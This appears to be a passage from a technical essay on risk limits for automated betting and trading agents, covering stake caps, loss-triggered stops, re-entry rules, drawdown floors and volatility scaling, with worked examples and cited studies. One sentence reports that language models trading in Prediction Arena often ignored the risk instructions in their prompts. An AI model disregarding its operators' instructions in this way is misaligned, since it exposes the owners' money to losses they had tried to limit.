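| 0.04 | A quarter | 0.0056 | 8% |

The bound slightly overstates the risk because the losing bet that crosses the 70 per cent line usually takes wealth some way past it. At a stake of 0.043, the true probability of crossing the line is between about 7.5 and 10 per cent. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd found a similar margin in a simulation with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes. Wealth fell below 70 per cent of its starting level in about 40 per cent of runs with the log-optimal bets, and in 7.3 per cent of runs with bets that satisfied the 10 per cent bound. Meeting the bound reduced the expected log gain from 0.062 to 0.043.

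When several bets are available, reducing them all by the same proportion isn't always best. In the same simulation, scaling down the log-optimal bets until the risk was 10 per cent gave an expected log gain of about 0.035, while choosing a new mix of bets at the same risk gave 0.047. In a second simulation, with a continuous range of returns, the two approaches performed almost equally well.

*On Kelly Betting* (2017) limits the average size of the worst drawdown instead. In its example, a bet gains 15 per cent with probability 0.95 and loses 95 per cent with probability 0.05. The stake that maximises expected log growth is 0.67 of wealth, and the average worst drawdown at that stake is about 90 per cent. Limiting this average to 20 per cent reduces the stake to about 0.1 of wealth. The worst drawdown never shrinks as betting continues, so the stake that meets the limit depends on how many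 bets the designer assumes.

The drawdown bound can look more precise than it is, because it depends heavily on the win probability. If p is really 0.52, a bettor who keeps staking 0.043 has a more than 70 per cent chance of eventually falling below the line, instead of 10 per cent.

Even an accurate average of 0.58 isn't enough to choose a cap when the regime is hidden, because one episode in ten is bad and a bettor who never stopped would eventually cross the line in every bad episode. But a learning agent does stop, and with a cap of 0.043, six straight losses at the start reduce the ideal agent's stake to zero while it still has about 79 per cent of its wealth. A somewhat higher cap might therefore keep the same risk below 10 per cent, but finding it would require simulating the agent and the cap together.

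### What a cap is worth when the belief may be wrong

An agent that stakes 0.16 on a belief of 0.9 has an expected log gain of 0.0129 if the belief is right, and an expected log loss of 0.0065 if the evidence supports only 0.6. The owner usually doesn't know which case applies.

With a cap of 0.08, the expected log gain is 0.0096 if the agent is right and about zero if it is wrong. The cap therefore costs 0.0033 in the first case and saves 0.0065 in the second. If q is the probability that the agent is wrong, the cap pays when

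0.0065q > 0.0033(1 − q)

which means that q has to be more than about one third. The break-even point depends on how tight the cap is:

| Cap | Log gain if the belief is right | Log gain if the belief is wrong | The cap pays if the agent is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0129 | −0.0065 | |
| 0.14 | 0.0127 | −0.0043 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.0110 | −0.0010 | 25% |
| 0.08 | 0.0096 | 0.0000 | 33% |
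| 0.04 | 0.0056 | 0.0008 | 50% |

A mild cap is easy to justify because growth is nearly flat around the best stake. Lowering the stake from 0.16 to 0.14 barely reduces growth if the agent is right. Lowering it to 0.04 makes sense only if the agent is wrong at least half the time.

A calibrated agent would make this correction itself. If it knew it was wrong one third of the time, it would use an average win probability of 0.56 and stake 0.12. Its expected log gain would be 0.0072, compared with 0.0064 for the overconfident agent, with or without the 0.08 cap. The calculation therefore supports a cap only when the agent fails to allow for its own mistakes.

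These figures apply to the opening bet, and the balance changes as the episode goes on. Once wins exceed losses by six, an agent that started at 0.9 stakes 0.196, while one that started at 0.6 would stake 0.178. The original error hardly matters by then, but a cap of 0.08 does more harm than it did at the start. The cap should therefore loosen after a run of good results if the only worry is a wrong starting belief, but good results don't justify loosening it if the worry is a sudden loss that the model leaves out. A cap can also tighten after losses, which makes it a forced reduction.

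### The caps of a prediction-market agent

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a trading agent, Raven-Agent, that uses several of these caps together. It trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer can't lose more than the purchase price, so a cap on money spent also caps the worst loss.

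A forecasting module estimates the probability that each contract will pay. Separate code ranks the contracts, keeps the best four and stakes a quarter of the log-growth amount on each. It reduces these stakes if the market has too little liquidity or if the round's total is too large. A final set of checks then rejects any order that would break one of three caps:

- The cap per trade limits the money in a single order.
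- The cap per event limits the money in all contracts that depend on the same event.
- The total cap limits the money in all open positions.

The same code applies a stop to each position and halts new trades after a set drawdown. Wang and colleagues don't give numerical levels for any of these limits, so another team could copy the structure but not the settings.

One of the agent's trades shows why it needs the first cap. In March 2026 the agent considered a contract, priced at 34.6 cents, that would pay if crude oil did not reach $100 by the end of the month. The agent put the probability of payment at 82 per cent. The stake that would maximize expected log growth was 72.5 per cent of its money. A quarter of that was 18.1 per cent, or $1,812 from an account of $10,000.

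The smaller stake leaves more room for error in the probability estimate. Repeated bets at the full stake would grow wealth only if the true probability were above about 60 per cent, while bets at a quarter of that stake would need it to be above only about 40 per cent. If the market price were right, both stakes would lose money over time.

The cap per event matters because the agent also looked at contracts on oil reaching $105, $110 and $120. If oil reached $120, it would pass all the lower levels too, and the agent would lose every bet against them. Staking 18 per cent on each of the four contracts would put 72 per cent of its money on essentially one forecast. The agent kept only the $100 contract.

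Wang and colleagues tested the trading rules by replaying the agent's archived forecasts. Staking $10 on each of 58 trades where the agent saw an edge lost 10.7 per cent of the money staked. Dividing the same total in proportion to the size of each edge lost 55.5 per cent. The agent was evidently most wrong where it saw the largest edges, and a cap per trade can limit the losses from this kind of error.

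The full system made 42 trades and gained 15.9 per cent. Flat $10 stakes on the same trades lost 4.7 per cent, so staking more on apparently better trades helped once the system had filtered out the weaker ones. The sample is small. Wang and colleagues also never varied the caps on their own, so the caps' contribution can't be determined from the replay.

In Prediction Arena, six language models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models often ignored risk instructions in their prompts, but a hard-coded cap kept them from putting more than 15 per cent of their money into any one market. All six still lost between 16 and 31 per cent. The cap allows losses of that size, because a model that loses 15 per cent of its money on one contract and 15 per cent of the remainder on another loses about 28 per cent in total.

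## Setting a stop that fires on losses

Unlike a cap, which limits the size of each loss, a loss-triggered stop limits the running total. The stop's designer has to decide which losses count, what the filter does when those losses reach the limit, and how the agent can resume acting afterward.

### Which losses count, and what the filter does

A stop on a single position fires when that position has lost a set share of its value. A fixed stop measures the loss from the purchase price. A trailing stop measures it from the highest price since the purchase, so it also fires when a profitable position loses enough of its gains. Neither protects the whole account, because the agent can open a new position as soon as the old one closes.

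A daily stop halts the agent when the account has lost, for example, 5 per cent since the morning. This works well against a faulty agent that sends bad orders quickly. But an agent that loses 4 per cent a day never triggers the stop and loses more than 18 per cent in five days. A stop on drawdown catches this slow decline, although it treats lost profits like lost capital. Designers can combine these triggers. Research Affiliates, an asset manager, uses stops on both individual positions and whole strategies.

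When a stop fires, the filter can close every position or only block new ones. Closing ends the exposure, but the agent has to sell at whatever price it can get. Blocking avoids forced sales, but existing positions can keep losing. Raven-Agent, Wang and colleagues' prediction-market agent, closes a position that hits its own stop but only blocks new positions when the whole portfolio hits the drawdown limit. If 40 per cent of the remaining wealth is in open contracts when drawdown reaches 20 per cent, and all of them drop to zero before their own stops can close them, drawdown ends at 52 per cent. An insulin pump that suspends delivery when glucose runs low has a similar weakness, because it can't remove insulin already in the body.

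A drawdown stop that closes every position can't reset itself, because cash barely grows and the drawdown stays where it was when the stop fired. Trading resumes only if a person or another rule restarts it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that none of the academic language-model trading agents it reviewed had a forced-liquidation rule or a recovery procedure triggered by a crash. Most of the evidence on stops therefore comes from ordinary investment strategies.

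### When a stop raises expected return

Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, analysed a rule that moves all the money from a strategy into a safe asset once the strategy's recent cumulative return falls below a threshold. The rule moves the money back after a single period with a high enough return.

Let r be the strategy's return in a given period and r_f the return on the safe asset. Let s be 1 when the money is in the strategy and 0 when the stop has taken it out. The return with the stop is then s·r + (1 − s)·r_f. Subtracting r leaves (1 − s)(r_f − r), which is zero whenever the money is in the strategy. The average of this difference is what Kaminski and Lo call the stopping premium:

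stopping premium = p₀ × (r_f − E[r | s = 0])

Here p₀ is the share of time spent out of the strategy, and E[r | s = 0] is the average return the strategy would have earned during that time. The stop raises expected return only if this average is below the safe return.

Suppose returns are independent, with mean μ above r_f. The stop depends on past returns, which don't help predict the next one, so the strategy's expected return is still μ while the money is out. The stopping premium is then −p₀(μ − r_f), which is never positive. If a strategy earns 5 percentage points a year more than cash, a stop that keeps the money out 10 per cent of the time lowers the expected return by half a percentage point a year.

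The stop also reduces variance, but when returns are independent, a smaller position reduces it more for the same reduction in expected return. Keeping the money out 10 per cent of the time reduces variance by at most 10 per cent, while holding 90 per cent of the position all the time reduces it by 19 per cent.

The result changes when losses tend to follow losses. Kaminski and Lo model this with

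r_t = μ + ρ(r_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t

where ε_t is unpredictable noise. If ρ is positive, a below-average return makes another one more likely. In their approximation, the last return before an exit is on average at least one standard deviation σ below the mean, so the next is expected to be at least ρσ below it. Leaving therefore raises expected return if

ρ ≥ (μ − r_f) / σ

The right side is the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 corresponds to a monthly ratio of about 0.29, so ρ, the correlation between one month's return and the next, would need to be about 0.29. If ρ is negative, the stop tends to sell just before a rebound.

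The proof assumes that the investor reinvests after one period. In this model the effect of a bad month fades quickly. With ρ = 0.3, a month one standard deviation below average lowers the expected return by 0.3σ in the next month but only 0.09σ in the month after that. Staying out for long can therefore forgo enough return to cancel what the first month out saved.

A stop can also help when the market switches between a good regime with mean return μ₁ and a bad one with mean return μ₂. Kaminski and Lo define the stop's accuracy as the share of its time out of the market that falls in the bad regime. The stopping premium is positive if the bad regime earns less than the safe return r_f and accuracy exceeds (μ₁ − r_f)/(μ₁ − μ₂). For US share futures, they estimated annual means of 22.3 per cent and −39.0 per cent. With a safe return of zero, accuracy would have to exceed about 36 per cent.

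These conditions apply to the strategy's own returns. A learned policy that cuts its exposure after losses has already exploited some of the persistence in market returns, so its own returns may be close to independent even when the market's aren't. A designer can check whether the conditions hold by running the policy on paper while the stop is active and comparing its average return with the return on cash.

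### What tests on US markets found

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on S&P 500 futures from January 1993 to November 2011, moving the money into ten-year Treasury futures after each stop. They varied the exit threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and measured losses over windows from three days to more than two years.

Stop-loss rules based on short windows mostly lowered returns, but rules that used monthly or longer intervals did better and raised returns in some settings. In one monthly setting, the stop raised the return by 1.5 per cent and reduced volatility by 5 per cent. The exit threshold affected the results more than the re-entry threshold did.

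This is encouraging but weak evidence for stops. The calculation left out trading costs, and some of the gain may have come from Treasury futures, which tended to rise when shares fell. Trying many settings on one 19-year history also makes it likely that some will look good by chance.

Later work showed that trading costs matter a great deal. Lo and Remorov (2017), in *Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs*, derived formulas that include these costs and tested stops on a large sample of individual US stocks. Tight stops did worse than holding the stocks, mainly because they traded too often. Stops could do better for stocks whose returns were persistent enough, and some reduced downside risk slightly.

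CXO Advisory's *Stop-losses on Stock Positions in Depth* gives more detail from the 2015 working paper, which covered 1964 to 2014. In simulations with regime switching, wide stops were attractive if volatility was low in the good regime and high in the bad one, and switches were rare. Each simulated trade cost 0.2 per cent, so a stop that led to ten exits and ten re-entries a year would cost 4 per cent a year.

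The historical data were less favourable. Stock returns were persistent in the first half of the period but tended to reverse in the second, and the gap between buying and selling prices often widened during crashes. Waiting a day before selling worked better than selling at once, especially with tight stops, because prices tended to recover during the delay. After adjusting for risk, wide stops based on ten-day losses did about as well as holding the stocks.

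Dai (2021) likewise found that stops had lower average returns than an optimised benchmark but reduced downside risk, especially in falling markets. The choice of period can easily make a stop look better than this. Arratia and Dorador (2019), in *On the efficacy of stop-loss rules in the presence of overnight gaps*, resampled the prices of 11 stocks from March to May 2017, when nine of them fell. A trailing stop improved the average return by more than 4 percentage points, but any rule that moved money out of those stocks would have done much the same.

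### A false stop in the betting game

A false stop fires although the hidden state is favourable. Suppose the ideal agent in the betting game has a stop at 20 per cent drawdown and loses its first two bets. Its stakes are 0.16 and 0.143, so wealth falls from 1 to 0.84 and then to 0.72. The probability of two opening losses is

0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.144 + 0.036 = 0.18

In 80 per cent of these cases (0.144 / 0.18), the regime is good, so the stop is false.

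Without the stop, the agent would stake 0.12 on the next bet. In the good regime this stake earns 0.0169 of log growth on average, and in the bad regime it loses 0.0314. The stop therefore forgoes

0.8 × 0.0169 − 0.2 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.0072

on the next bet. The cost per bet rises as the episode continues, because an agent still in the game would learn which regime it faced. In a long episode it approaches 0.016.

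The stop also fires very often, because any two losses in a row trigger it. In the good regime, this happens after an average of 8.75 bets. In a long enough episode, the stop is almost certain to fire in either regime, so the share of stops that are false approaches 90 per cent, which is the share of episodes that are good. CFA Institute (2026) similarly argues that because investment growth compounds, cutting short the time in the market can do as much damage as large losses.

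A fairly modest error in the agent's starting belief can justify the stop after two opening losses. The stop saves money on the next bet if the probability of the bad regime is above 0.0169 / (0.0169 + 0.0314), or about 35 per cent. After two opening losses, the probability is above that level if fewer than about 81 per cent of episodes are good, instead of the 90 per cent that the agent assumes.

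A cap changes when the stop fires. If the filter also limits each stake to 0.08, two losses leave wealth at 0.846, and the stop needs a third:

| | Log-growth stakes | Stakes capped at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening losses needed to fire the stop | 2 | 3 |
| Wealth when it fires | 0.72 | 0.779 |
| Probability of that many opening losses | 18% | 7.9% |
| Probability that the regime is then good | 80% | 73% |
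| Expected log growth forgone on the next bet | 0.0072 | 0.0041 |

The extra loss is further evidence for stopping, although most of these stops are still false alarms. Designers should set the cap and the stop together, because a 20 per cent stop is very tight for an agent that can lose 16 per cent in one bet and considerably looser for one that can lose only 8 per cent.

### Overshoot

The stop at 20 per cent took effect at a 28 per cent loss, an overshoot of 8 percentage points. The filter can act only between bets, so the last losing bet can carry wealth past the limit. If drawdown is just below the stop level D and the agent then loses a share c of its wealth, the final drawdown is

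1 − (1 − D)(1 − c)

With D at 20 per cent, this gives a drawdown of up to 36 per cent for a stake of 0.20 and about 26 per cent for a stake of 0.08. To keep drawdown within 20 per cent with a cap of 0.08, the stop has to fire at about 13 per cent. But it then fires after two opening losses instead of three, so avoiding the overshoot causes more false stops.

In a market, c is the loss after the price crosses the stop and before the sale goes through. Shares often open at a different price from the previous day's close, and a stop can't trigger a sale in between. In 27 years of prices for 30 large US stocks, Arratia and Dorador found overnight gaps of more than 0.1 per cent on about 78 per cent of days. Most were small, and adding realistic gaps to their simulations did not weaken the overall case for stops. A rare large gap can still take the loss far past the stop.

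*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that 97.5 per cent of a live fleet's gross losses stayed within the declared stops, so overshoot can be small in practice.

Selling as soon as the price crosses a line creates a different problem when the price quickly recovers. Arratia and Dorador also simulated flash crashes, in which the price fell by 5 to 35 per cent and recovered fully within an hour, about once a year. None of their rules allowed re-entry, so a false stop left the money in government bonds for the rest of the year. These are average annual returns in one of their price models, with overnight gaps included:

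| Rule | Without flash crashes | With flash crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the stock | About 5.0% | About 5.0% |
| Trailing stop at a fixed percentage | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Stop based on recent daily price ranges | 4.0% | −2.2% |
| Stop when short-term average prices fall below longer-term ones | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The flash crashes didn't trigger the rule based on average prices because one hour of low prices barely moves an average over several days. For the same reason, the rule would respond slowly to a lasting crash. Even with flash crashes, the trailing stop had a higher Sharpe ratio than holding the stock because it reduced volatility so much.

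### Letting the agent back in

When trading resumes after a stop, the filter has to measure drawdown from a new starting point, because measuring from the old peak would make the stop fire again at once. But resetting the peak allows a further loss of at least 20 per cent. Suppose the ideal agent returns immediately after falling to 0.72 and loses its next two bets. Its wealth drops to 0.576, 42 per cent below the original peak. An owner who wants to limit the total loss needs a second stop, measured from the original peak, that no automatic rule can reset.

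A waiting period is the easiest rule to enforce because the filter needs only a clock. It suits brief disturbances such as flash crashes. It works badly in the betting game because a bad regime lasts for the whole episode. After a false stop, a wait of ten bets gives up at least 0.072 of expected log growth.

The best window length depends on the kind of market, which the agent can't observe. CXO Advisory describes a test that combined fast and slow exits with fast and slow re-entry, using three-month and twelve-month windows. Fast exit with fast re-entry worked best in markets with several brief corrections. Fast exit with slow re-entry worked best in falling or sideways markets. Slow exit with fast re-entry did better in a rising market with occasional crashes.

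Human approval is more useful when the losses may come from something outside the model, such as a corrupted price feed or a software fault, because a person can investigate the cause and a restart rule based on elapsed time or a belief about regimes cannot. But people are slow, and losses affect their judgement. Kaminski and Lo describe a "snake-bite" effect, in which investors become reluctant to return to a strategy that has lost them money. A reviewer can also fail in the opposite way, by approving every restart without looking. If four stops in five are false, that reviewer will be right 80 per cent of the time and may never learn to recognise the stops that were justified.

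Re-entry by recovered belief uses the evidence that arrives during the stop. In the betting game the agent sees each result even when it stakes nothing, so a separate monitor can keep updating the probability of the good regime. Suppose the filter lets the agent bet again when this probability returns to 0.9. After two opening losses, the later results must include two more wins than losses. In the good regime this takes ten results on average. In the bad regime the agent still returns to a losing game in (0.4/0.6)², or 44 per cent, of episodes.

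Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces these false returns to about 20 per cent of bad episodes, but doubles the average wait in good ones to 20 bets. *Optimal Trend Following Trading Rules* (2020) studies a related problem in which an investor must decide when to buy and sell without observing the market's regime. An investor who returns by mistake pays trading costs twice, so it is sensible to require stronger evidence for returning than for staying in.

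The belief rule fails if the belief caused the losses. An overconfident agent will soon be confident enough to resume trading, so the monitor needs its own model and starting belief, which the policy can't change. Even a separate monitor doesn't help with a regime missing from both models. The rule also needs evidence that arrives without trading. If the agent learns only from its own completed orders, the stop becomes permanent, because the agent's belief can't recover while those orders are blocked.

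Even with a correct belief, a choppy market can make the agent leave after losses and return after the recovery. Suppose results repeat in a pattern of two losses followed by two wins. The stop fires after each pair of losses, and the belief returns to 0.9 after each pair of wins. The agent with the stop therefore takes every loss and misses every win:

| Times the pattern has occurred | Wealth without a stop | Wealth with a stop and belief-based re-entry |
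|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

A waiting period of two bets would produce the same losses. This sequence is deliberately unfavourable to the stop, but it shows why the number of automatic restarts needs a limit. The filter could allow one automatic restart when belief recovers and require human approval after a second stop. In this example, wealth would have fallen to 0.52 by the time a person was consulted, so an owner who can't tolerate that loss should require approval after the first stop or use a lower cap.

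## Forcing the position down as losses or risk grow

A forced reduction keeps the agent betting after losses, but the stepped schedule in the betting game sets no floor on wealth because the permitted stake never falls below 0.05. Three opening losses leave wealth at 71.8, and a fourth takes it to 68.2. Wealth stays above a floor only if the permitted stake shrinks towards zero as wealth approaches that floor.

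### Exposure in proportion to the surplus

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, derived a rule that shrinks the position as losses grow. Their investor refuses to lose more than a fixed share of the highest wealth reached so far. If the peak is 100 and the share is 30 per cent, the floor is 70, and it rises with every new peak. They assumed that the investor's attitude to percentage gains and losses doesn't depend on wealth. The best investment in the risky asset is then proportional to the surplus of wealth over the floor.

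Constant-proportion portfolio insurance is an older strategy with the same formula:

exposure = m × (wealth − floor)

The investor chooses the constant multiplier m. In portfolio insurance, the floor doesn't depend on the portfolio's past gains. If wealth grows from 100 to 150 and the floor stays at 70, the surplus is 80, and the investor could lose all the profit and more. Under the drawdown rule, the floor rises to 105 and the surplus is 45.

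When wealth is at a peak, a gain also raises the floor, so the surplus grows by less than it would shrink after an equal loss. A gain of 10 from a peak of 100 lifts the floor from 70 to 77 and the surplus from 30 to 33, while a loss of 10 cuts the surplus to 20. Grossman and Zhou found that the risky investment can therefore be expected to fall when wealth is at a peak and to rise when wealth is close to the floor.

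The formula was derived to give the investor's best exposure. A filter can instead use it as a ceiling and let the learned policy choose any exposure below it.

An agent that trades at intervals can't use an arbitrarily large multiplier m. If the price falls by a fraction J between two trades, the agent loses m × J × surplus, so its wealth stays at or above the floor only if m is at most 1/J. This limit doesn't apply to an investor who can trade at every instant while prices move without jumps. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the strategy also does not always achieve the highest long-run growth when trades happen at intervals.

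### The cap when prices can fall to zero

De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, worked out the strictest version. Let X be current wealth, Z its peak, q the share of the peak that the investor must keep, and A the share of wealth in risky assets. In the worst case, all the risky assets become almost worthless before the next trade. Wealth then falls to just above X(1 − A), which must be at least qZ. Dividing by X and rearranging gives

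A ≤ 1 − q(Z/X)

If prices rise instead and wealth reaches a new peak, the floor rises to q times the new wealth. Wealth is above the new floor by definition, so the same cap covers both cases.

The derivation assumes that a price can fall almost to zero or rise without bound between two trades. A short position could then lose any amount, so the rule bans short sales. It also rules out borrowing, because A cannot exceed 1 − q. Measured in money, the cap equals the surplus, so it is the portfolio-insurance formula with a multiplier of 1.

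With q = 0.7, the table compares this cap with a looser one for assets whose price can fall by at most 25 per cent between trades, which allows a multiplier of 4:

| Fall from the peak | Largest exposure if prices can fall to zero | Largest exposure if prices can fall by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% of wealth | 120% of wealth |
| 10% | 22% | 89% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

The strict cap is very cautious for a broad share index traded daily. The looser cap allows borrowing at the peak and depends on a guess about the largest gap. If the price falls by 40 per cent in one step, an agent at the strict cap loses 12 per cent of its wealth, while an agent at the looser cap loses 48 per cent and exceeds the limit by 18 percentage points.

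### The lock at the floor

The betting game fits the strict assumption exactly, because a losing bet costs the whole stake. Suppose the filter applies the cap with q = 0.7 to the ideal agent, starting from wealth of 100. The first two stakes, 0.16 and 0.143, are below the cap. Two losses take wealth to 72, where the agent wants to stake 0.12 but the cap is

1 − 0.7 × (100/72) ≈ 0.028

A third loss leaves wealth at exactly 70. The cap is now zero, and it stays at zero because wealth can't change without a bet. The agent can never bet again, although the regime is still good with probability 0.73.

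After two opening losses, the agent is already likely to end up locked at the floor. Whenever the cap binds, the agent stakes its entire surplus, so each bet either doubles the surplus or wipes it out. The surplus is now 2, and it has to grow to 4, 8 and then 16 before the agent's preferred stake fits under the cap again. That takes three wins in a row, which has probability 0.19. In the other 81 per cent of cases, the agent loses its surplus and stays at the floor permanently.

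A confident agent reaches the lock sooner. If it is certain of the good regime, it stakes 0.2, falls from 100 to 80 after one loss, and reaches the floor after a second. Any two consecutive losses have this effect, so the rule triggers as easily as the 20 per cent stop did, and it does not let the agent re-enter.

Letting the agent stake only part of the surplus avoids the lock. If the cap is halved, the permitted stakes over three opening losses are 0.15, 0.088 and 0.048, and the surplus shrinks from 30 to 15, 7.5 and 3.75 without reaching zero. A smaller fraction leaves more room:

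| Share of the surplus the agent may stake | Stakes on bets 1, 2 and 3 | Wealth after three losses | Stake on bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.16, 0.143, 0.12 | 63.4 | 0.091 |
| All | 0.16, 0.143, 0.028 | 70.0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.15, 0.088, 0.048 | 73.8 | 0.025 |
| A fifth | 0.06, 0.051, 0.043 | 85.4 | 0.036 |

Half is still too much for an agent that always stakes the maximum. Below the peak, a win multiplies the surplus by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so one of each leaves three quarters of it. Even in the good regime, the average log change in the surplus is

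0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034

per bet. Sooner or later the agent sinks towards the floor and doesn't recover. It never quite gets there, but the difference may not matter in a market with a minimum order size. With an account of $1,000, six opening losses at the maximum reduce the permitted stake to $2.34.

The surplus grows in the good regime only if the agent stakes less than about 39 per cent of it, and it grows fastest at 20 per cent. That 20 per cent is the same log-growth stake as before, applied to the surplus instead of to all the agent's wealth. When wealth is at its peak, the agent therefore stakes 6 per cent of it instead of 20 per cent, which halves expected log growth in the good regime.

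The designer could also let the recorded peak decay over time, so that a locked agent eventually regains some surplus. But this also lowers the floor, so 30 per cent is no longer an absolute limit, even if the owner meant it as one.

The agent in this example is partly at fault because it chooses its stake as if the cap didn't exist. An agent that took the cap into account would reduce its stake earlier, because a loss now reduces what it may stake later.

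### Learning under a drawdown limit

De Franco and colleagues tested agents that account for the cap when they plan. The agents divided their money between three risky assets and cash that earned nothing, and could trade every two weeks for a year. They had to keep at least 70 per cent of their peak wealth. The hidden state was each asset's drift, or average return, which stayed fixed during the year. The agents initially estimated the three drifts at 5, 2.5 and 12 per cent a year.

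The learning policy treated these estimates as uncertain and updated them after every return with a Kalman filter, which applies Bayes' rule when the noise and the prior are normally distributed. The non-learning policy treated them as exact. Neural networks computed both policies by working backwards from the final date. A third, simpler strategy divided the whole surplus equally among the three assets.

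These are the results over 1,000 simulated years:

| | Learning | Non-learning | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 9.34% | 6.40% | 3.85% |
| Standard deviation of final wealth | 11.88% | 16.67% | 13.80% |
| Average of each year's worst drawdown | 1.53% | 6.54% | 4.70% |
| Worst drawdown in any year | 11.74% | 27.18% | 21.83% |

The learning policy held about 10 per cent of its wealth in risky assets on average, far below the roughly 30 per cent the cap would have allowed. It invested almost nothing until it had seen the first return, then divided its money between the first and third assets, and held only the third in the second half of the year. The non-learning policy kept the maximum the cap allowed in the third asset all year.

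So the limit determined how much the non-learning policy invested, while the learning policy mostly kept its exposure down by itself. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a better belief helps more than a tighter limit. Because both policies had the same limit, the comparison doesn't measure the limit's value.

The size of the gain is specific to the model, in which the learning policy's prior was the distribution that generated the drifts, trading was free, and the drifts never changed during the year. The returns also look too high for the published settings. If about 10 per cent of wealth produced a return of 9.34 per cent, the invested money earned very roughly 90 per cent in a year, yet the highest expected drift was 12 per cent. Given the stated volatility and uncertainty about the drift, the non-learning policy's holding should have made final wealth vary by about 8 per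 cent, but the reported figure is twice that. The simulated drifts therefore appear to have differed far more than the annual figures suggest, and large, lasting differences are the easiest to learn.

Real drifts are much harder to learn. For an asset with 22 per cent annual volatility, like the third one, a year of prices gives a drift estimate with a standard error of 22 percentage points.

The learning policy's advantage in returns also depended on how uncertain the starting estimates were. When De Franco and colleagues cut the variance of the prior to a sixth, the learning policy earned 3.87 per cent and the non-learning one 4.35 per cent. The learning policy was slower to commit to the third asset, which was usually the best choice. Its average drawdown was still about half that of the non-learning policy, at 2.51 against 5.21 per cent. At twelve times the original variance, the learning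 policy earned an average of 130 per cent in a year, but we can infer little about any real market from that figure.

The worst drawdowns deserve less weight than the averages. In a second set of 1,000 years with the original settings, the learning policy's worst drawdown was 5.46 per cent, compared with 11.74 per cent in the first set.

De Franco and colleagues enforced the cap with a penalty during training, so it was not an external limit by the test used for the betting game. No simulated drawdown exceeded 30 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the networks always obeyed the cap. A policy could invest 40 per cent of the portfolio in these assets and still stay above the floor in every simulated year, because none of the assets is likely to lose most of its value in two weeks.

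### Scaling exposure to measured volatility

A forced reduction can respond to measured risk before any loss occurs. The usual measure is volatility, and a common rule divides a constant by the recent variance:

exposure = c / (recent variance)

If volatility doubles, variance quadruples and exposure falls to a quarter of its previous level. The constant c sets the average level of exposure. This kind of limit matters most for an agent that ignores volatility when it sizes its positions.

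Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, tested this rule on the US stock market and several well-known investment strategies, setting each month's exposure from the variance of the previous month's daily returns. An investor who weighs average return against variance should hold a position proportional to average return divided by variance. High volatility tends to persist into the next month but does little to predict that month's average return. The ratio is therefore lower after a volatile month, and the investor should hold less.

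From 1926 to 2015, the scaled portfolio earned 4.86 per cent a year beyond what its exposure to the ordinary market portfolio explained. Moreira and Muir estimate that scaling raised the Sharpe ratio by 25 per cent. After the crash in the autumn of 2008, the scaled portfolio moved almost entirely into cash and returned to the market only as volatility fell. Its largest losses came in calm periods such as the 1960s, when it had more market exposure than the ordinary portfolio.

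*On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) applied the same rule to 103 stock strategies. Scaling raised the Sharpe ratio in 53 of them and lowered it in 50. Only eight of the improvements were statistically significant, and most of those involved momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers.

The two findings are compatible. Like Moreira and Muir, Cederburg and colleagues found unexplained returns, in 77 of the 103 strategies. But to turn such a return into a better portfolio, an investor has to combine the scaled and unscaled versions in the right proportions, which are known only afterwards. When Cederburg and colleagues estimated the proportions from past data alone, the combination did worse than the unscaled strategy in 72 of 103 cases, after allowing for risk. For the market itself, the Sharpe ratio was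 0.42 with the combination and 0.46 without it. They attribute the failure mainly to instability in the relation between the two versions, which made past data a poor guide to the future.

The evidence for higher returns is therefore doubtful outside momentum strategies. But a limit only has to hold exposure down when risk is high, and for that it is enough that volatility persists, which neither side disputes. A filter also can't reproduce the full strategy, because it can reduce the agent's positions but can't increase them in calm markets. The closest evidence on a strategy restricted in this way is Moreira and Muir's finding that their gains remained under tight limits on borrowing.

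The persistence of volatility doesn't help when the bad state is no more volatile than the good one. In the betting game, a unit stake has a variance of 0.96 in both regimes because win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from one half, so a volatility rule would permit the same stake in each. A drawdown rule would at least respond to the losses.

Even when the bad state is more volatile, volatility scaling lags behind the change, as a VaR cap does. Suppose daily volatility again jumps from 1 to 4 per cent, and the filter measures variance over the last 22 trading days. With typical returns, the permitted exposure changes as follows:

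| Trading days since the jump | Measured daily volatility | Exposure with daily updates | Exposure with monthly updates, if the jump comes just after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 23% | 100% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 12% | 100% |
| 22 | 4.0% | 6% | 6% |

With monthly updates, the agent can hold its full position through a month in which the standard deviation of returns is about 19 per cent instead of 5. Daily updates help a great deal, but the position is still at full size on the day volatility jumps, which may be the worst day. The delay also keeps the position small for a time after the market calms down, so the agent can miss part of a recovery.

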